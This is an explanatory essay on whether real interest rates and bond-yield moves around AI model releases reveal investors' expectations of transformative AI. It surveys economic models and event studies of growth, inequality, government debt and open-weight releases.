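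The paper has gone through several revisions. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result in the June 2026 version as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. The theory is the same, but the 2026 version also covers uncertainty that makes people save more, and an appendix lists models in which AI-driven growth would lower real rates or leave them flat.

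### Low rates in 2023, higher rates in 2026

Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues published their post. The US 30-year real yield averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, which meant that buyers who held it to maturity would lose money after inflation.

"AGI and the EMH" concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit from it. The paper considered it reasonable to trust the market, which it described as "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. With a well-known set of forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as input, the paper's model produced much higher interest rates than the actual ones. By 2022 Cotra's median date for transformative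 AI was 2040.

Real yields have risen since the end of 2022. In their study of the 2026 stock market, Wachter and Wachter used a yield of 2.7% on inflation-protected American government bonds to discount dividends. Because those dividends stretch far into the future, the closest comparison is the 30-year yield at the end of 2022, which was 1.6%, or about 1.1 percentage points lower.

If the formula is right, a yield of 2.7% still rules out a widespread belief that explosive growth is certain and near, but not a belief that there is a substantial chance of it. If AI alone had caused the 1.1-point rise, and investors were considering an outcome so extreme that an extra dollar would be worthless, they would be giving that outcome a 28% chance of happening within 30 years. The 2023 conclusion that markets expect no great change for 30 to 50 years is therefore too strong for 2026.

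Nobody can say what the yield would be without AI, either. The ten-year real yield rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. A change that large would hide the effect of a 20% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within ten years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that slower population growth, longer retirements and ageing have also affected rates. They argue that explosive growth would outweigh these influences, but this is true only if investors are nearly sure of such growth, not if they give it a 20% chance.

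Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since autumn 2023, according to Andrews and Farboodi. If investors saw even a 50% chance that AI would end humanity or make money nearly worthless by 2040, the yield on a bond due that year would be about 5 percentage points higher. The gap between the forecasts and the bond market looks wide. Either bond buyers disagree with the forecasters, or they expect much milder effects from human-level AI, or the formula leaves out something important. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

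### AI and the neutral rate

The rise in real rates probably had little to do with AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that keeps the economy steady once temporary shocks have passed. Nobody can observe it, so economists estimate it from surveys, economic models or bond prices. Many of these estimates fell for decades but have risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

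Most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch also added up the changes in four bond-based estimates over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, a sizeable move against the overall rise.

Government borrowing is the other popular explanation. An older study that Christensen and Rudebusch cite found that long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the projected government deficit grows by 1% of GDP. By that estimate, the projected deficit would have had to grow by more than 4% of GDP to explain a rise of 1.1 points on its own. Christensen and Rudebusch examined 52 pieces of news about the American budget, from the 2020 stimulus to the 2025 tax law, and found that this news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate. News from Federal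 Reserve meetings accounts for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

Policymakers at the Federal Reserve disagree about what AI will do to the neutral rate. Michael Barr, a governor, argues that AI will raise it because companies need to borrow for investment and households that expect higher wages will save less. Chow and colleagues make essentially the same argument about households. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI expands what the economy can produce and lowers costs, so the Federal Reserve can keep rates lower without causing inflation. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, concedes that this argument "isn't completely nonsensical" but rejects its conclusion.

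Much of the disagreement is about timing. If households and companies spend in anticipation of AI's gains, demand rises before output does, and rates must rise to restrain it. If output rises first, rates can fall. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Warsh expects spending on AI to raise measured prices over the next year and AI to lower inflation later. So far the evidence favours higher demand in the short run. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, though lower investment in housing offsets this for now, and that lower inflation from AI is not yet evident.

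A rise in rates caused by data-centre construction would also be weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth. Companies may borrow heavily for AI because they expect good profits over the next five years, even if they expect the economy to grow at its usual pace.

Lisa Cook, another governor, thinks that strong investment may have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that the rate could fall if AI widens inequality, according to MishTalk's *Feds Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*. The main theoretical dispute about the formula also centres on inequality.

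### Who gets the gains

In the formula, g is the growth the lender expects in their own consumption, which can differ from the growth of the whole economy. If AI made the economy grow by 11% a year and everyone shared the gains equally, the interest rate with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% would be 12%. With the same γ and ρ, a worker who expects to lose their job to AI and to consume 1% less each year would be willing to lend at 0%.

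Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if only a rich minority gains, its reluctance to save should still have the most effect on prices. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. But rich households save a larger share of what they have, which weakens the first argument. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI mainly enriches such households, so total saving rises and interest rates fall.

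In Chen's model of AI shares as insurance, the effect of a possible singularity on interest rates depends on who gains from it. The typical household in the model ends up poorer after the singularity, so a 1% yearly chance of it lowers the one-year safe rate by about 2.2 percentage points. If the household's consumption instead rose by half, as total consumption does, the same chance would raise the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

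Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of unequal gains, and they give opposite answers. In the first, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI one day replaces all human labour and that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and richer households control more of them. Each household's share depends on

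(its capital / average capital)^λ

With λ = 0, every household gets an equal share of the AI labour, and the model reduces to the growth case of Chow and colleagues. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour, and with λ = 2 it gets 21% more.

Households therefore compete to own capital before AI arrives. They all consume less to do so, so nobody's share grows. When λ is 1 and households believe forecasts like Cotra's or those on Metaculus, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

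A rush to save can raise interest rates because capital brings a claim on future AI labour and bonds do not. Suppose households see a 2% chance that AI will arrive next year, and that each dollar of capital would then bring a claim worth $4. The claim is worth 8 cents a year on average, so households will accept a return of 3% on capital but want 11% on a bond. In the model, the extra saving pushes down the return on capital, but the bond rate stays high.

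The result depends on that difference between capital and bonds. If future AI labour went to people in proportion to all their wealth, including bonds, the race would make people more willing to lend and so lower interest rates. Actual rates are also well below 10%. Even speculative-grade American companies paid only about 8.4% on average in October 2026, before subtracting inflation. Either most households do not hold the beliefs that Maresca's model assumes, as he thinks likely, or they do not expect wealth to give them control of AI in this way.

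In Maresca's second model (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who live on their wages and have no access to those assets save as much as they can before AI takes their jobs. Because they can only lend safely, their saving pushes down the safe rate. The equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast.

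Shareholders in this model could borrow from workers at a near-zero interest rate to buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. The rate stays low only if something stops them, presumably the risk of the shares, since investors who demand a 20% premium must think they could lose a great deal.

The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues includes a model in which people cannot insure their own incomes. Interest rates in that model are lower than in the basic formula but rise just as much with growth. The model assumes that each person's income risk stays the same when the economy grows, whereas the workers in Maresca's model save because AI threatens their wages. The dispute therefore depends on whether the people who set the price of safe bonds expect AI to make them richer or poorer. According to Blockworks, Maresca says his two papers "bracket" the theoretical possibilities, which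 leaves a range from near zero to 16%. If he is right, a low yield is compatible with a widespread belief in transformative AI.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may lower neutral rates for some years by increasing demand for safe assets. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain when rates fall, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

### New things to buy

Another objection applies even if everybody gains equally. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people, which may be wrong if AI creates new things to spend money on. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, presents this objection from Nicholas Decker. If AI will develop a treatment in 2040 that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, people who expect it have good reason to save for it, however rich they will be by then.

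The 2023 paper accepts the point in principle, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high even if consumption grows without limit. In that case, explosive growth would not raise interest rates, though the risk of extinction still would. The same is true if people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, since growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave them no better off.

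A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* gives a sensible assessment. New goods prevent anyone from reading investors' beliefs about AI directly from interest rates. But most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would probably also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them, so low rates are still some evidence that few investors expect AI to make them much richer soon.

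### Betting on higher rates

Reading long-term interest rates as a forecast of AI assumes that people who foresee transformative AI can push bond prices to the right level. It is hard to see how they would profit from doing so, since nobody could collect if AI killed everyone and the winnings would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. A fund manager who is right about 2045 also has to keep clients until then, which is the problem Shleifer and Vishny model. And if investors look only about five years ahead, as DellaVigna and Pollet found for industries affected by births, transformative AI expected in 2040 would not affect yields until the mid-2030s.

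Chow and colleagues reply that if rates are too low, nobody has to wait for AI to arrive to benefit. An investor can bet that real rates will rise, and the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. People and charities can also borrow while rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. Chow and colleagues estimate that if the market is wrong, investors could make more than $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone, which should tempt many people.

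Traders can bet on rising rates, but doing so is dangerous. At a real yield of 1.6%, a 30-year inflation-protected bond whose only payment is a dollar at maturity costs about 62 cents. If the yield jumps to 5%, the price drops to 23 cents, and a trader who sold the bond short gains 63% of the sale price. But if the yield first falls by one point, the price rises to 84 cents and the short seller loses 35%. Yields moved by much more than a point in 2022 alone, so a trader using borrowed money could easily go bankrupt before rates rose.

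Someone who expects the world to end in ten years would like a 30-year loan with nothing to repay until maturity, but lenders do not offer households such loans at anything close to the government's rate. Many people who believe in short timelines therefore cannot borrow enough to affect bond yields. The reply applies best to large investors, and it requires many of them to foresee transformative AI and to expect others to agree within a few years.

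So far, investors who took the advice have made money. An investor who shorted that bond at the end of 2022 could have bought it back in 2026 for about 49 cents, adjusted for inflation and assuming the 2.7% yield that Wachter and Wachter used, for a gain of about a fifth before the costs of the trade. But Christensen and Rudebusch's evidence suggests that AI was not the reason rates rose, so the bet probably made money for reasons unrelated to the forecast behind it.

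## Bond yields around the release of AI models

Long-term interest rates depend on government budgets, population ageing and central banks as well as AI, so their level is weak evidence about any one of these. A change in rates around AI news with a known date is easier to link to AI. Andrews and Farboodi used this approach to study US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model.

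Bond yields fell around the releases. The interest-rate formula implies that they should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was a little closer. At some maturities the average yield dropped by more than ten basis points, and it was still lower thirty trading days (about six weeks) after the release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

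Andrews and Farboodi chose the four laboratories because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. They counted only major updates to each laboratory's main series of models, which gave one date in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

The yield measurements start thirty trading days before each release because news can leak. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Yields typically began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release, earlier than such access would explain, though rumours may partly account for the early fall.

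Such long windows overlap. Sixteen windows of 61 trading days add up to 976 days, and a year has about 250 trading days, so an average day in 2025 fell within nearly four of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. For a day 3 days after one release and 12 days before another, the expected change is α(3) + α(−12), where α(j) is the typical change j days after a release. Adding up α from day −30 to day 30 gives the total effect of a typical release. This is exact only if all releases have the same effect. The windows also leave few ordinary days in 2025 for comparison.

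### Shuffled and shifted dates

Yields often move by a tenth of a point for reasons unrelated to AI, and 30 events is a small sample. To estimate how often chance alone would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 lists of random dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as the real list. They then recalculated the total effect for each list. If 100 of the random lists gave a deeper fall than the real one, the probability of a fall that extreme by chance would be 2%. Doubling this to allow for equally extreme rises would give a p-value of 0.04.

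This test assumes that laboratories choose release dates more or less at random within a year, but one laboratory may hurry out a model after a rival's release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that keeps the real dates and their spacing, and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it covers only the 22 dates up to early July 2025.

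The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities of both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. The good and bad news groups are explained below.

| Releases | Shuffled dates, 15 days either side | Shuffled dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
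| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The finding that yields stayed lower for six weeks comes from the longer window. For all releases together, chance would produce a change that extreme 13% to 15% of the time. The evidence that yields fall in the weeks around a release is fairly good, but the evidence that they stay lower for six weeks is much weaker.

Other news could also have caused the fall. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, and bank panics lead investors to buy government bonds, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that leaving out any single date hardly changed the result. Leaving out two or three sometimes made it statistically insignificant but did not reverse it. The fall around good news also held at long maturities when they controlled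 for economic surprises and market volatility, and when they drew the false dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows around 26 releases, which leave less room for unrelated news, and corrected the date of one Google model by seven weeks. Over the 75 days in their windows, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day, or about four basis points per release and one percentage point in total. But it also fell by about 1.35 percentage points in total in three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's meetings between 2020 and September 2025, so falling yields were not unique to days with AI news.

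### Good news and bad news

A new model can disappoint investors as well as impress them. To tell the two apart, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. They counted a release as good news, meaning only faster expected progress, if the forecast date had moved closer, and as bad news if it had moved further away.

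Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases. Around the 13 bad-news releases they did not rise, and any fall was too small to distinguish from chance. This alone does not prove that yields responded differently to the two groups, because the bad-news group is small and its estimates are noisy. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. For the 20-year yield, the correlation between the rankings was 0.59 over the shorter window, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought their dates forward most. Over the longer window the correlation was 0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

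Metaculus is an imperfect measure of news. Its forecasters do not bet money and may update slowly. The question also depends on robotics, and a new chatbot reveals little about that. Any AI news in a six-week period can also move the median forecast.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that yields did not rise around the bad-news releases because the news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases and 0.5 points around bad-news ones. Their explanation is plausible, but that probability was already close to its ceiling by autumn 2023, so the two averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023.

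### From yields to beliefs

To turn the fall in yields into a change in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the rates that today's yields imply for lending that starts in the future. If a 10-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, the forward rate for the second decade is about 3%. They assumed that AI will change growth permanently after ten years. Their model is a version of the interest-rate formula for lending from year 10 to a later year h:

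forward rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²(h − 10)σ² + other influences

The symbols have their earlier meanings, except that δ now covers any extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money stops mattering) and σ is uncertainty about the permanent growth rate. Errors in that rate add up over time, so greater uncertainty would lower forward rates more at longer horizons.

Andrews and Farboodi took the average change in forward rates around releases and subtracted the average change around all dates, which should remove the other influences. Forward rates on inflation-protected bonds had fallen by 0.098 percentage points, by almost the same amount at every horizon from 11 to 20 years. Uncertainty therefore seems to have played little part, which leaves

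change in δ + γ × change in g = −0.098

If γ = 2 and δ did not change, expected yearly growth fell by 0.049 points (0.098/2) per release. If g did not change, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points per release. Any combination of the two changes whose effects add up to −0.098 points fits equally well.

These numbers are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, they imply a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, enough to lower it from 2% to about 0.5%. With γ at 0.53, the average that Chow and colleagues estimated from many countries, the fall would be about 5.5 points, which would mean investors expected the economy to shrink.

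If the other reading is right, investors must have put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT, since a probability cannot fall below zero. That is about a one in four chance per decade. Without this risk, the 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 would then have been about −1.3% instead of 1.6%.

Comparing ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also tests that reading. Suppose the chance of an extreme outcome within 20 years falls from 10% to 8%. Both kinds of bond due in 20 years gain the same amount, about 2%, because a payout from either bond would be worthless in that outcome. But around releases, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones at maturities of nine years and more. Changing odds of an extreme outcome therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and investors may also have expected lower inflation.

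If investors had lowered their growth forecasts, professional forecasters would probably have lowered their ten-year growth forecasts too. Surveying them shortly before and after major releases would be a good test. If their growth forecasts rose while yields fell, something other than lower growth expectations would have to explain the fall in yields.

### Safer government debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields by making the government more likely to pay its debts without inflation. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises at least in proportion, but most spending does not. Health spending on the old depends on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage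 points lower each year, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue over a decade and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, about 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. If investors fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 70 basis points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. At that ratio, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 percentage points per release to explain the fall. That is about a quarter of the change in Andrews and Farboodi's model, and in the opposite direction.

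This explanation is attractive because it needs only a small change in beliefs, but it relies on investors who value budgets decades ahead. Kung and his colleagues calculate that the government's expected surpluses over the next 30 years are worth −$12.5 trillion, so all of the debt's value comes from what happens after 2055. Congress might also spend the windfall or cut taxes. Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a very large productivity gain could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that longer lives, displaced workers, higher interest rates and other effects of AI could offset more than half of that improvement.

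If AI news makes government debt safer, Treasury yields should fall by more than the yields of other good borrowers. Kung and his colleagues found that the gap between top-rated corporate bonds and Treasuries widened very slightly. Andrews and Farboodi found no widening in a broader set of corporate bonds around good-news releases, and the cost of insuring American government debt for five years barely changed. AI news might also have made companies safer, so the gap is an imperfect test.

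Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates suggest that safer debt explains at most part of the fall in yields. Around the AI model releases they studied, the real interest rate for the five years starting five years ahead fell by about 0.63 percentage points. Their estimates of the neutral rate over the same future years, which exclude the compensation investors demand for holding long bonds, fell by an average of 0.28 points. Safer debt would mainly reduce that compensation and expected inflation, so it leaves a little under half of the fall in the real rate unexplained.

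### Gains that go to savers

AI could also lower interest rates by enriching people who save a lot. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), machines take over workers' tasks, so more income goes to the owners of capital. Owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they grow richer. Once the economy settles down, the interest rate is

ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If owners become 10% richer, it falls to 1.9%, about the size of the average fall around a release.

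With these illustrative numbers, one release would therefore have to make owners about 10% richer in the long run. Share prices should then have jumped, but neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several AI laboratories use, moved consistently around releases.

The pattern across bond maturities does not fit well either. In the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, the interest rate rises during the investment boom, because companies compete for funds, and falls only after they have installed the new capital. Good news should therefore raise short-term yields and lower rates for the distant future. But inflation-protected yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases.

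Unequal gains from AI can also affect bond yields through the people who lose. In Maresca's second model, workers without shares save in safe bonds before they lose their jobs to AI, and in Chen's model, the typical household expects to end up poorer. Data on who saves would distinguish Caballero's explanation, which requires rich owners to save more, from Maresca's, which requires workers in exposed jobs to save more. Christensen and Rudebusch report that saving rates do not support any of the explanations so far.

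### Open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, to the closed ones that laboratories keep on their own computers. In its sample of 23 open and 24 closed models, the 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. With both kinds together, the effect was close to zero.

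The choice of laboratories therefore matters. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, included DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that releases open models, but the main sample no longer does. In a separate check, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by DeepSeek and Meta to the 30 in the main sample. If an open release raised yields by as much as a closed one lowered them, the average fall would shrink to a little over a third of its size. They still found a fall around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

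The difference between yield changes around open and closed model releases is more reliable than the rise in yields around open ones. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but in some of Björkegren's tests the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren also split the releases by the models' quality, their distance from the best model, their country of origin and the change in the Metaculus forecast, and none of these mattered consistently. Trying several splits makes it more likely that one will look important by luck. The lack of a clear Metaculus effect in this sample weakens the case that yields respond to the speed of AI progress.

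If the difference is real, it counts against the safer-debt explanation. Open models should also raise productivity and tax revenue, perhaps by more than closed models, because they are cheaper to use. The difference fits Caballero's argument better, since open models leave less of the gain with a few owners. It would also fit investors expecting more growth after open releases.

Björkegren suggests another possibility, that open models lead many kinds of companies to borrow and build their own systems. If so, borrowing by companies outside the technology industry should increase after open releases. Part of the difference in yields reflects inflation, because it is 27–30 basis points on ordinary 30-year bonds but 15–18 on inflation-protected ones.

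### Reading the fall as a forecast

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved the price of bonds with no direct connection to it. The fall in yields around closed releases is decent evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but it does not show whether they expect faster growth. Expectations of faster growth lower yields if they make government debt safer or enrich savers, and raise yields if everyone expects to share the gains.

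An ordinary productivity gain, rather than a transformative one, could explain a ten-basis-point fall in yields. One estimate is that a rise in the projected deficit of 1% of GDP adds 25 basis points to long-term real rates, so a productivity gain would only have to reduce the projected deficit by 0.4% of GDP to lower them by ten.

The falls are also small compared with other movements in yields. From January 2020 to September 2025, the ten-year yield rose by about 3.25 percentage points on days outside Christensen and Rudebusch's AI windows. In May 2026 the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed this partly to heavy investment in AI. Technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt worldwide by early June. Borrowing on that scale can raise yields gradually, and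 an event study would not detect a rise that isn't tied to a particular date. Releases could therefore lower yields while the AI boom as a whole raises them.

These bonds are almost useless for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. If investors had expected the effects to begin in, say, 2040, forward rates for later years should have moved differently from those for earlier years, but rates fell by nearly the same amount at every horizon from 11 to 20 years. The movement before releases shows at most that some investors heard about new models early.

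The studies of release dates all stop in 2025, so it would help most to test the many models released since. Researchers could choose the windows, the list of laboratories and the Metaculus question in advance, and then test whether yields still fall around good news about closed models and rise around open ones.
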